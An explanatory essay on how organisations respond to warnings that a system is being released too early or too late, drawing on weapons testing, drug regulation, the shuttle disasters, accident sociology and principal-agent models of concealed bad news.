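# How organisations respond to warnings that a system is being released too early or too late

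## What a readiness warning is, and the two ways to be wrong

A readiness warning is a statement, made before or during a system's release, that the system is not fit for use or cannot be made fit by the planned date. Release, which the armed forces call fielding, means giving the system to people who will use it outside tests. Engineers, testers, auditors and medical reviewers have given such warnings about weapons, aircraft, spacecraft and medicines, and more recently people inside and outside AI companies have given them about AI models. A delay warning, by contrast, is a statement that holding back a useful system is causing harm that its release would prevent.

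Organisations often discount these warnings. This is sometimes a mistake, but many readiness warnings are false alarms about systems that would have worked acceptably. Telling when it is a mistake to discount a warning takes some knowledge of who warns whom and of the consequences of each kind of error.

### From development to use

US weapons procurement is a convenient example because statute and published policy spell out the roles. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide for procurement staff, describes the stages of a large weapon programme. After an analysis of the need and a round of prototypes, a contractor completes the design and builds the system, and testing against the design begins. The factory then makes a small first batch, a stage called low-rate initial production. Military users test that batch, and a further decision allows full-rate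 production and deployment.

The programme manager runs the project and is responsible for its cost and schedule. Testers find out what the system does. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, divides their work into types. In developmental testing, contractors and government staff check the design and report the results to the engineers. In operational testing, government testers judge whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. The definition of operational testing in *Title 10 US Code* stresses realistic combat conditions and "typical military users". A radio can meet its full specification and still fail an operational test because a tired crew cannot work its menus. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. Certifiers vouch for something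 narrower, such as the system's ability to exchange data with other equipment. The milestone decision authority is the person who decides whether the programme may proceed.

Testers do not make that decision. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars a major programme from going beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete. A programme can meet this condition even if its results are poor. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the test plan in advance. It then reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable. The testers are independent of the manufacturer, whose employees may take part only in the jobs they would do for the system in combat.

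Operational testers traditionally work on systems from the first production batch, so some production comes before the most realistic test. This is a mild case of concurrency, the practice of starting production or use while development and testing are still under way. Concurrency makes late discoveries expensive. Charles McQueary, then head of DOT&E, wanted operational testing to be "a time of confirmation, not discovery", as Seglie reported in *The ITEA Journal*. GAO's auditors find that it is frequently a time of discovery, and they blame much of this on programmes starting from optimistic assumptions about how the system will perform in tests.

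A reform that began in November 2025 is changing who decides whether a programme proceeds. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that programme managers now answer directly to a "portfolio acquisition executive", the single official accountable for a group of programmes. In July 2026 the US Air Force delegated milestone decisions to these executives, with some exceptions (AFACPO, *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*, 2026), so in many programmes the official accountable for delivery also decides whether to proceed.

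### What a warning can be about

People who warn about a release may be making any of three claims.

- The system is defective. An operational tester who reports that a missile misses its target in rain is making this claim, and a further test can usually check it.
- The date cannot be met. This is a forecast about the project, and it may be true of a system with no known defect at all. GAO's 2026 review of 104 costly weapon programmes found an average of over 12 years to deliver a capability and spoke of "overly optimistic time frames", as Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports. GAO also found programmes that were putting off interim milestones. Some of them left the final delivery date where it was.
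- Waiting does harm. *Drug Evaluations*, an essay on medicines regulation in the United States, argues that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guards against approving bad drugs and largely ignores the benefits that patients lose when it keeps good drugs off the market.

The first two claims are readiness warnings and the last is a delay warning. If managers keep the date despite a warning about it, that warning tends to turn into one about defects, because they often cut the testing at the end. A readiness warning and a delay warning can both be true of the same system. For example, a vaccine may have an unresolved safety question while people are dying of the disease.

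### Where a warning can fail

A warning can fail because nobody sends it, the recipient does not take it in, or the recipient takes it in but does not act on it.

Someone has to turn the available signs into a warning before it can be sent. Klakegg, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying and acting on early warning signs in complex projects*, define a sign broadly as any observation or message that indicates a future or incipient problem (or, strictly, a future benefit). Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, a study of warnings about war and mass atrocities, argue that researchers should separate such signs from warnings. For example, a vibration reading is a sign, and an engineer who writes in a memo that the aircraft should not fly because of the vibration is giving a warning. Many signs never become warnings. Klakegg and colleagues' interviewees described people who felt uneasy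 about a project but kept quiet because they could not justify the feeling.

There may also be no sign because nobody is looking. GAO (2026) found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight. The office's staff told the auditors that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). DOT&E later removed 90 of the 173 programmes that were on its oversight list in May 2025, though some had been cancelled or merged.

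Failures to act are easier to document, because the warning is on file. One public-sector interviewee told Klakegg and colleagues that their organisation was good at identifying early warning signs but poor at letting them affect decisions. Others said that projects met documented concerns with reassurance and promises that the work would "run even faster".

Haji-Kazemi, Andersen and Klakegg (2015), in *Barriers against effective responses to early warning signs in projects*, use a similar division, taken from the management theorist Igor Ansoff. Information passes through a surveillance filter (what the organisation chooses to collect), a mentality filter (what the recipient accepts as relevant and realistic) and a power filter (what those in charge allow to influence the decision). The two divisions match closely, but Ansoff's surveillance filter belongs to the receiving organisation and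 leaves out the employee who knows something and says nothing. Faculti's *Warning about War* presents a similar framework, by Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Otto, for what it takes for warnings to be "listened to, believed and acted upon".

Haji-Kazemi and colleagues also surveyed project staff in Norway in 2014, receiving 86 replies from about 350 people contacted. When asked how strongly their projects had responded to the signs they identified, 35% of respondents answered 4 or 5 out of 5, and 31% answered 1 or 2. Yet 80% rated the freedom to express opinions in their project at 4 or 5. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that the difficulty lies in acting on warnings rather than raising them. But more than half of the respondents were project managers or leaders, who are badly placed to know what their subordinates have kept to themselves.

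### The two errors and the threshold between them

Suppose that a warning has arrived and that the decision-maker has understood it. Whether to hold the release still depends on two possible mistakes.

| | The system is sound | The system is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | Correct: users get the benefit | Released too early: harm *H* |
| **Hold** | Released too late: loss *B* | Correct: the harm does not occur |

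Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, use the statistical terms Type I and Type II errors for approving bad products and rejecting good ones. The distinction also applies outside regulation. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, built a theory of organisational reliability around both errors and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle in 1986. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, an advocacy page by critics of the agency, has a table of nearly the same errors for medicines and adds that only the victims of a harmful approval are identifiable, which affects who gets the blame.

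Let *p* be the chance that the system is faulty, given all that the decision-maker knows. Count the two correct decisions as costing nothing. Releasing then costs *pH* on average, and holding costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Holding is the cheaper choice when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The rule comes from medicine. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write this threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. In a release decision, holding the release corresponds to treatment and a fault corresponds to disease, so the two letters change places and the formula is otherwise the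 same. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, apply related reasoning to drug trials to find the trial design that minimises the expected loss from the two errors.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*. If a faulty release does nine times as much damage as a needless delay, we can set *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, which gives a threshold of 1/10. A 10% chance of a fault is then enough to justify holding, so requiring proof of a fault sets the bar far too high. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. For a drug against an otherwise fatal disease, delay may do more harm than a fault would, in which case the threshold rises above 50%.

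The decision-maker may not feel the losses in these proportions. Schedule pressure consists of the consequences people on a project face when a date slips, such as a lost bonus, an angry customer or a threatened budget, whether or not the system is ready. The harm from a faulty release falls largely on users, often years later, when the official responsible has moved on. If the decision-maker bears all of *B* but only a third of *H*, their personal threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

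In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 10% are faulty. Testers warn about 80% of the faulty systems and 30% of the sound ones.

| | Testers warn | Testers do not warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Sound** | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| **Total** | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Of the 350 systems that draw a warning, 80 (23%) are faulty. That is well above the 10% at which a release should be stopped when everyone's interests are counted, but below the 25% at which this decision-maker would stop it. The other 77% of warnings are false alarms, so the decision-maker can truthfully say that most such warnings in the past came to nothing.

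Over the 1,000 systems, ignoring every warning costs 100 × 9 = 900 units. Heeding every warning costs 270 for needless delays and 20 × 9 = 180 for the faults that testers missed, or 450 in all. The decision-maker's own cost, though, is 300 for ignoring the warnings and 330 for heeding them. Ignoring them is therefore slightly cheaper for the decision-maker even though it doubles the total cost, so someone could choose to do it without being stupid or acting in bad faith.

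The margin is small, and better testing could close it. If the testers gave warnings for 25% of the sound systems instead of 30%, a warning would mean a 26% chance of a fault, and this decision-maker would hold the release. Meyer and Otto similarly argue that the literature on conflict prevention puts too much emphasis on political will and takes the quality of the warnings for granted.

The formula assumes that no further information is available, but organisations can often run another test. Pauker and Kassirer dealt with this by deriving two thresholds, between which more testing is the best course. For a release, that means going ahead when a fault is very unlikely, holding when it is likely enough, and testing further in the middle range if the test is worth the delay. A fault must also be defined carefully. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the classic formula double-counts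 when doctors define the disease by the outcome they hope to prevent. The equivalent mistake is to call a system faulty only if it goes on to cause an accident. It is safer to let *p* be the chance of a specific flaw, such as a cracked valve, and *H* the average harm that the flaw does in use.

The 10% of faulty systems can change too. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, and chooses whether to experiment further and whether to submit. Which firms' products lead to which error then depends on how much experiments cost the firm and how long they take. A record of past false alarms may therefore be a poor guide once the sponsors or their incentives have changed.

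### What inquiries leave out

Most detailed accounts of readiness warnings come from official inquiries, which are held after disasters. If the decision-maker in the earlier example releases all 1,000 systems, investigators will look into the 100 that fail and find a warning on file for 80 of them. Because no one has a reason to look for the 270 warnings about systems that worked, it will seem that warnings were nearly always right and that managers nearly always ignored them. The investigators will have correctly measured the share of failures that were preceded by a warning, which is 80%, but the decision-maker needed to know the share of warnings that indicate a fault, which is 23% (80 of 350).

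Warnings that worked are missing too. If a manager listens, holds the release and has the fault fixed, there is no accident to investigate, and often no way to tell whether there would have been one. Klakegg and colleagues describe an organisation that reviewed all its projects every quarter, which allowed it to stop the failing ones. Cases like that rarely produce a public report. Klakegg and colleagues also note that post-mortems of unsuccessful projects find signs that were evident well before the final failure, but a search of successful projects might find plenty of signs as well. The survey by Haji-Kazemi and colleagues has a related weakness, because it asked respondents for the most important problems in their projects and then for the signs of those problems. Experiments on hindsight have also found that knowing the outcome makes the signs look clearer than they were.

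Inquiries are still good evidence of how a particular warning was passed on and where it stopped, but they are poor evidence of how often warnings deserve to be heeded. To find that out, researchers have to start from all releases, good and bad. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist behind the model of regulatory errors above, did so for American medicines. According to the Harvard Gazette, he examined the timing of FDA approvals back to 1950, including the period after a 1992 law required the agency to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts. Approvals bunched in the last two months before the deadline. Harvard Magazine reports that drugs approved in that window were two to seven times more likely to receive a "black box warning", the most serious kind on an American drug label, and that the researchers checked whether these drugs had been riskier to begin with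 and found no sign of it. Because the comparison includes drugs that turned out well, it avoids the bias of studying only disasters. It does not show whether any reviewer had objected to those approvals, and studying that would require warnings recorded before anyone knew how the drugs would turn out.

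## Sociological explanations of why warnings lose force

A decision-maker who bears only part of the harm from a faulty release has a reason to discount warnings. Sociologists who study accidents have mostly asked instead how a whole organisation, including people who gain nothing from an early release, can come to treat a sign of danger as normal. Their theories differ over how much anyone knew about the danger, and the choice of remedy depends on this.

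### Hazards that build up unnoticed

The British sociologist Barry Turner developed the theory in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) from the reports of public inquiries. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, describes his model in stages. At first, people in an organisation share beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions to match. Events then occur that contradict those beliefs, but people overlook or misread them. Turner called this stage the incubation period, which can last for years. Eventually an incident sets off the accumulated faults and the disaster begins. Rescue follows, then an inquiry, and the organisation revises its beliefs.

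Turner gave four groups of reasons why people miss the events of the incubation period:

- They hold rigid beliefs, concentrate on a lesser "decoy" problem, or dismiss complaints from outsiders.
- The situation is complex and the relevant information is scattered or buried in noise.
- The official precautions are out of date or unknown, so a breach does not stand out.
- They are reluctant to fear the worst, and play down the danger even as things start to go wrong.

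He also thought that all organising creates some blindness, because organisations coordinate by getting decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". A project team cannot keep reopening every question, so a hazard can grow unnoticed if it concerns a question the team has treated as settled. Powerful groups influence which questions are settled, because they can specify the kinds of hazard that they recognise.

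Turner's definition of incubation covers only events that people failed to perceive or misperceived. If the only cause was a poor response to a recognised warning, he tended to call the event an accident rather than a disaster. His theory therefore applies better to the vibration reading that nobody put in a memo than to the memo that a manager read and overruled. It predicts that investigators will find pieces of the warning spread among people who never put them together. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, describes the same process as a filtering of signals, in which problems build up because people do not recognise the warnings and so do not act on them.

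### How a departure from the standard becomes normal

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied engineers who did notice the signs. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from the design standard because it has not yet caused a failure. She sets out the mechanism again in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Her main example is the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to them, but in 1981 engineers found erosion after the second flight. What followed went roughly like this:

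1. The engineers analysed the damage and calculated that the seal could tolerate more of it. They accepted the erosion and flew again.
2. That decision became a precedent. When the next flight came back without damage, they believed they had fixed the problem.
3. Damage returned, sometimes worse. A bad flight might precede a clean one, which made the signal mixed. Other incidents had such unusual circumstances that a repeat seemed unlikely. Once erosion was frequent, it looked like the machine behaving as predicted.
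4. NASA downgraded the problem in its official risk categories, so anyone who consulted them later read that it was minor.

The shuttle's foam insulation, which broke off and hit the vehicle during launch, went through a similar process, but foam damage counted as maintenance from the first flight. The designers had expected damage to the heat-shield tiles and budgeted for repairs. Vaughan found a series of worried memos about the O-rings but none about the foam. When people have fully normalised a hazard, they may not file any warnings about it.

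Vaughan adds two conditions that kept the process going. The first is production pressure, which she calls the "culture of production". Vaughan (2024) recounts in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* that NASA won approval for the shuttle by persuading Congress that it would more or less pay for itself, and based the budget on a launch rate that it never achieved. Managers still stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but they would not delay a launch to fully analyse an ambiguous problem that the vehicle seemed to be tolerating.

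The other condition is structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work hides the seriousness of a problem from the people who could intervene, even if nobody conceals anything. Before each flight NASA held a four-level review, with critics from other specialities at every level and 150 people at one of them. But engineers fixed the problems found at one level before going on to the next, so their original assessment gained supporting data as it moved up the levels. Vaughan says the review rarely delayed a launch for a technical problem. Safety staff relied on the project for their information and could not run their own tests. On this account, adding another layer of review will do little unless the reviewers have their own evidence.

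To find out why tight budgets and schedules do not always lead to disaster, Vaughan compared NASA with American air traffic control, which faces both but has stayed safe. Controllers argue openly with each other and management, belong to a union, and since the 1990s have had a legal right to help design new technology. When a Boston facility moved into a large new control room in 2004, controllers used to working elbow to elbow could no longer hear one another, so a group of managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room and the division of the airspace. The comparison is valuable because it includes an organisation that did not fail, but aircraft are standardised and the shuttle was experimental, so the technology may account for much of the difference.

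### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (first published in 1984), Charles Perrow starts from the technology and classifies systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly they are coupled. In an interactively complex system, components can affect each other outside the expected sequence, including in ways nobody designed. A tightly coupled system has no slack, so one failure leads to the next before operators can step in. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the system's structure, although it may be rare.

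It is hard to give a useful warning of an accident when nobody has imagined the combination of failures that would cause it. A critic can say that the system is too complex, but no test will confirm that. More alarms and safeguards may make things worse by adding complexity. Perrow points out that tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. The remedy is to simplify the system, make its parts less tightly coupled, or do without it.

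Perrow did not think most accidents were of this kind. In passages quoted in *Barry Turner*, he attributes most accidents in risky systems to major failures that someone could have prevented, and later writes that the vast majority of disasters have organisational causes. When engineers have watched a seal erode for years, its failure is hardly an unforeseeable interaction. Perrow's two dimensions, complexity and coupling, are also difficult to apply. According to the 1997 edition of Turner's book, completed by Nick Pidgeon, they are probably not independent of each other.

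Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others asked instead how some organisations run hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, and called them high-reliability organisations. In the NASA volume, La Porte lists their common features: technical competence, strict quality assurance, redundancy, decentralised decisions, and an unusual willingness to reward people who find and report errors without blaming anyone. Outside watchers, such as congressional committees, help to maintain these features. Weick emphasises noticing weak signals early and letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

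In an organisation like this, people can give a warning at little risk to themselves, and it passes through few people before reaching someone who can act on it. We should therefore expect many reports of small problems and few disasters, and a manager who hears no bad news should be uneasy. La Porte argues that high-reliability organisations must care about production as much as safety, so a shuttle that never launches is also a failure.

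Research on these organisations has the opposite bias to official inquiries. The researchers picked organisations with good records, so one with the same habits and a bad accident would not have been in the sample.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's side, because few organisations have had stronger reasons to avoid an accident. Sagan found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives. His abstract for a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, explains why safety has limits. Redundant safety devices often share a hidden weakness, so that one event disables several of them. Tight coupling spreads a failure quickly. The parochial interests of an organisation's members also restrict what it learns from accidents and near-accidents.

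Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. It does count against the idea that a good record proves a system is safe. But no American nuclear weapon has exploded in an accidental nuclear detonation, and a defender of the high-reliability school can say that the safeguards held. Neither theory specifies how many close calls to expect in a decade, so no number of them could settle the dispute. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises both sides. It calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic and proposes a different systems approach.

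### Budgets, missions and blame

Political scientists had written about parochial interests before Sagan. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains government decisions partly by organisational routines and partly by bargaining between officials whose views depend on their posts. Morton Halperin, in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), argued that career officials tend to equate the national interest with the health of their own organisation, above all with its "essence", the work its dominant group regards as its proper mission. James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) adds that agencies often value autonomy more than a bigger budget.

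These ideas predict that people's response to a readiness warning depends on whose programme it threatens. Air force officers who discount a tester's doubts about their new bomber may be persuaded by similar doubts about the navy's missile. If Wilson is right, they may also resist even a cheap fix proposed by an outside tester, because accepting it would concede that outsiders have a say.

Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) examines how officials protect themselves from blame. They can manage how events are presented, shift responsibility to someone else, or choose policies and procedures that leave them least open to criticism. Avoiding blame can lead them to release too early or too late. A drug regulator who expects more blame for a harmful approval than for a slow one will tend to delay, while a programme manager who expects to lose the job over a missed date will tend to release.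 Written warnings matter a great deal on this view because they later prove that the recipient knew. An official may respond by holding the release or by asking colleagues to stop putting their concerns in writing.

The bureaucratic accounts are too flexible. After the event, an analyst can usually find an interest that fits whatever the agency did. The accounts can be tested only if the analyst states the officials' interests beforehand and predicts which warnings they will heed.

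### Did the managers know?

After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the media usually reported that managers had knowingly taken a risk and broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan argues that records in the National Archives contradict this account, and that managers and engineers followed the rules and believed a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed. In an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book, Perrow complained that she had substituted culture for power in her explanation, when managers had overruled their engineers.

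The disagreement fits the threshold calculation given earlier, in which a warning meant a 23% chance of a fault. A manager who knowingly trades safety for schedule accepts that figure but releases anyway, because they would hold the release only if the chance were above 25%. A sincere manager may use the proper threshold of 10% but release because they believe the chance is 2%. We cannot tell from the decision alone which manager made it, though other evidence could help us distinguish them.

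| Evidence | Managers knowingly trade safety for schedule | Managers sincerely think the risk acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes and messages | They put the risk higher than the official papers do | They agree with the official papers |
| The deadline moves at no cost to the managers | They hold the release | They see no reason to hold |
| Clear new data reveal a fault | They proceed if the personal cost of delay is high enough | They change their minds |

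Vaughan's best evidence is the engineers' own analyses from the years before the accident, in which the people closest to the hardware repeatedly judged the erosion acceptable. The complete official paperwork is weaker evidence, because Hood's blame-avoiding official would also fill in every form. NASA's decision to stop flights for a cracked fuel duct is also weaker evidence, because a calculating manager would do the same when disaster was close to certain.

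Vaughan's case is weaker for the managers who made the final decisions. She herself reports that in both shuttle accidents managers reversed the burden of proof by asking worried engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly, although the normal rule was to prove that it was safe. In the 2003 Columbia case, managers also held engineers to the proper channels while relying on one influential person's opinion themselves. They may well have been sincere, but they were not simply following the rules.

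The people who trade safety for schedule and budget can also be different from the people who believe the system is safe. Politicians and senior administrators set a schedule and a budget that left no time to investigate ambiguous problems, and engineers then reached honest conclusions from thin evidence. Vaughan comes close to saying this in a line from her book, quoted in a SuperSummary study guide: "cost/schedule/safety compromises were normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike." If compromise is routine, someone can make it every week without seeing it as a choice against safety.

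If managers knowingly override warnings, organisations can change their incentives by penalising concealment, or give the power to stop a release to someone who is not responsible for the release date. If managers sincerely believe their decisions are sound, punishment achieves little, because their replacements will inherit the same beliefs, and fear of blame may discourage the reports on which high-reliability organisations depend. Independent tests, records of trends and people with a duty to challenge the project's analysis would help more. If people above the managers make the trade-off, the schedule has to match the money available. The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended both this and an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Such an authority makes sense whether or not the managers are sincere, provided that it can run its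 own tests.

### Recognising normalisation before a failure

Engineers regularly accept anomalies. On the shuttle, they found them on many parts after every mission. A fair objection to the idea of normalised deviance is that people use the term only when an accepted anomaly has killed someone, and describe accepting the others as experience. Vaughan concedes that each decision about the O-rings seemed correct and routine when the engineers made it.

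The best reply is that the standard exists before the failure. The shuttle's design specifications permitted neither O-ring erosion nor foam debris. Without knowing the outcome, an observer in the early 1980s could have recorded that a part was outside its specification, that NASA kept flying without fixing the problem, and that the amount of damage it accepted was growing. After the Columbia accident, NASA set up a centre to re-examine recurring anomalies that its engineers had judged harmless, going back to the start of the shuttle programme.

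This addresses the objection about recognition but doesn't show how often normalisation is dangerous. A specification can be too strict, and engineers who relax one after a severe test are acting on what they learned. Measuring the danger would take a study like Carpenter's of drug approvals, counting both the accepted departures that caused harm and those that did not.

An organisation can ask why it accepted a departure. Good reasons include understanding the cause and having tested the system under worse conditions than it will meet in use. A run of successes is a poor reason unless it is very long. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on each flight, the probability of 24 safe flights would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 100, NASA would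 have needed about 300 flights without a loss.

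## Formal models of hidden bad news and schedule pressure

Economists and other modellers assume what each person in an organisation knows and wants, then work out what that person will do, whereas sociologists have to reconstruct what people believed. The models can show that staff would hide bad news or rush a release even if nobody was careless or deceived. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions, so we need to know which assumption produces it and whether anyone has checked that assumption.

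### What an early warning costs

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, consider a company that hires someone to run a project. Economists call the company the principal and the employee the agent. Events happen in this order:

1. The company sets the terms of pay.
2. The agent works hard or slacks, and the company cannot see which.
3. The agent privately learns *x*, the chance that the project will succeed. Hard work tends to raise it.
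4. The agent reports *x* to the company, truthfully or not.
5. The company cancels the project or lets it finish, and then pays the agent.

The agent is indifferent to risk and tries to maximise average pay minus the cost of effort. Pay cannot fall below a minimum, so the company cannot fine the agent for failure.

If the company never cancels the project, the cheapest way to get hard work is to pay the agent the minimum plus a bonus for success. Since the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's report, the agent gains nothing by lying, and the company gets the news at no extra cost. The company can also act on the news in ways that don't affect the project, such as licensing another firm's technology in case its own fails.

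If the company cancels the project instead, it never learns whether the project would have succeeded, and success was its only evidence that the agent worked hard. An agent who expects no pay after a cancellation will claim that all is well, so the company has to pay for the warning. But agents who slack get bad news more often than agents who work hard, so this payment partly rewards slacking. To keep agents working hard, the company must also raise the bonus for success.

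Here is an example with invented numbers. A project earns $100,000 if it succeeds and loses $100,000 if it fails, so it is worth finishing if *x* is above 50%. If the agent slacks, *x* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. If the agent works hard, *x* is the better of two such draws. Hard work costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000, and the minimum pay is zero. If the company cancels every project with *x* below a cutoff *z*, Levitt and Snyder's formulas are

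success bonus = $1,000 / (*M*₁ − *M*₀), and warning bonus = *z* × success bonus,

where *M*₁ is the average of *x* or *z*, whichever is larger, when the agent works hard, and *M*₀ is the same average when the agent slacks. With no cancellation these averages are 2/3 and 1/2, so the success bonus is $6,000. With a cutoff of 50% they are 17/24 and 15/24, and the bonus doubles.

| Company's policy | Success bonus | Warning bonus | Average pay | Average profit after pay |
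|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancels | $6,000 | none | $4,000 | $29,300 |
| Cancels below 40% | $9,300 | $3,700 | $6,400 | $34,400 |
| Cancels below 50% | $12,000 | $6,000 | $8,500 | $33,200 |

With the 40% cutoff, an agent who learns that the project's chance of success, *x*, is 30% can expect 30% of $9,300, or about $2,800, from keeping quiet. The agent admits the problem because doing so pays $3,700. An agent whose project has a 60% chance can expect more from letting it run. The company pays most for success, less for a warning that stops the project, and nothing for a failure without a warning. Levitt and Snyder prove that the company never loses by ranking pay in this order.

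The most profitable cutoff in the example is about 40%, although projects between 40% and 50% lose money on average. At 45% the average loss is $10,000. Only 9% of projects fall in this range when the agent works hard, so letting them finish costs the company about $900 per project started, while the lower bonuses save it about $2,100. The company therefore earns the most by promising in advance to keep some projects that lose money on average.

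That promise is hard to keep. Once the agent has admitted to a 45% chance, the company would rather cancel. If agents expect it to do so, the only cutoff they will believe is 50%. Suppose also that hard work costs $2,000 instead of $1,000. The company then makes slightly more if it pays for hard work and never asks about problems ($25,300) than if it asks for warnings but lets the agent slack ($25,000) or pays for both warnings and hard work ($24,700). A company that could keep its promise would make about $28,500. Levitt and Snyder suggest ways to make the promise credible, such as letting the agent decide whether to cancel, moving the team off site with its own budget, or having a boss who is too busy to interfere.

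A senior manager who lets a doubtful project continue may therefore be following a sensible policy towards staff. This is a poor justification for releasing a dangerous system, though, because in the model the company, not its users, bears the whole loss from a failure.

The result holds only if the person who has the news is also the person whose work the company wants to judge. A tester who had no part in building the system can report a fault without revealing anything about their own effort. Levitt and Snyder explain the value of independent auditors this way, and add that an auditor who has missed a fraud then has a reason to hide it. They say they can't test the model directly because it is simple and they lack systematic data. Their evidence is anecdotal, and includes honour codes that punish people less if they come forward.

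In *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018), an agent working for an investor divides time between looking for proof that a project will work and looking for a fatal flaw. An agent who earns nothing for finding a flaw puts off looking for one, because finding it would end the job. The investor does best either to pay nothing for bad news or to pay as much for it as for good news. In some cases the investor should reward bad news only when the project looks promising at the start, because the investor then expects to pay for it less often. This result would support rewarding bad news from safety testing, since sponsors usually think their systems are promising, but the investor in this model is only trying to avoid wasting money.

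### Concealed faults and the "90% syndrome"

Levitt and Snyder model a project with one agent and one report. In a large development project, many teams depend on one another's work, so a fault that one team hides becomes part of what the next team builds. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) simulates how this concealment affects the completion date. The title is what people at a defence contractor called the weekly meeting of team leaders, because all the leaders were hiding that their parts were late.

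They wanted to explain the "90% syndrome", in which a project gets to about 90% complete on schedule, stalls, and takes about twice as long as planned. A manager at one company told them that its products took 225% of the projected time on average: "We can tell you how long it will take, plus or minus a project." Their main data came from two chip projects at an American semiconductor firm, which they called Python and Rattlesnake. Python had a 39-week plan, was 73% complete at the deadline, and took 69 weeks. Rattlesnake had a 34-week plan and was 79% complete at the deadline, but tests of two successive prototypes found serious problems, and it took 81 weeks.

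Ford and Sterman describe how the model works in a companion article, *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*. A team finishes a task and checks it. If the check reveals a fault, the team agrees a correction with whichever team caused it, and someone redoes the work and checks it again. If the check misses the fault, the task counts as finished and other teams build on it. If a later test exposes the fault, the work goes back to its source, and every team that built on it must redo its part. Reported progress rises smoothly until the late tests because it includes work with undiscovered faults.

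Concurrency makes this worse, because teams that start early rely on unfinished specifications and have done more work by the time anyone finds a fault. The researchers set the amount of overlap in the model by asking Python's staff how much design work people could do with a given share of the specifications. The marketing representative and the product architect thought designers could start with few specifications, but the designers said they needed most of them.

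In the model, when a team hides a fault it has found, the task moves on as if it had passed the check. Hiding faults does not increase the number of mistakes the team makes. The table compares simulations of Python in which the definition, design and prototyping teams conceal either none or all of the faults they find. The final test team always reports what it finds.

| | No known faults concealed | All known faults concealed |
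|---|---|---|
| Completion time | about 62 weeks | about 77 weeks |
| Work done, including rework, as a share of the project's scope | 134% | 200% |
| Errors left in the product, as a share of scope | under 1% | 6.8% |
| Time saved by overlapping the work 50% more | almost 30 weeks | 11 weeks |

In the simulation, concealment makes the project look faster for most of the original schedule but adds about 15 weeks at the end. Without concealment, the project is still about 23 weeks late. Unnoticed faults and a plan with no time for rework are enough to cause most of the delay, so a late stall in a programme is weak evidence that anyone was hiding something.

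Ford and Sterman tested the effect of changing how much the work overlaps. In a version of their model where teams conceal half of the faults they find, 50% more overlap shortened the project by 22%, and a further 50% shortened it by only another 6%. The first increase raised the errors left in the product from 5% of scope to 6.7%. They also recommend rewarding early disclosure and using shared computer models of the design, which make clashes between teams' work hard to hide, but they did not simulate either measure.

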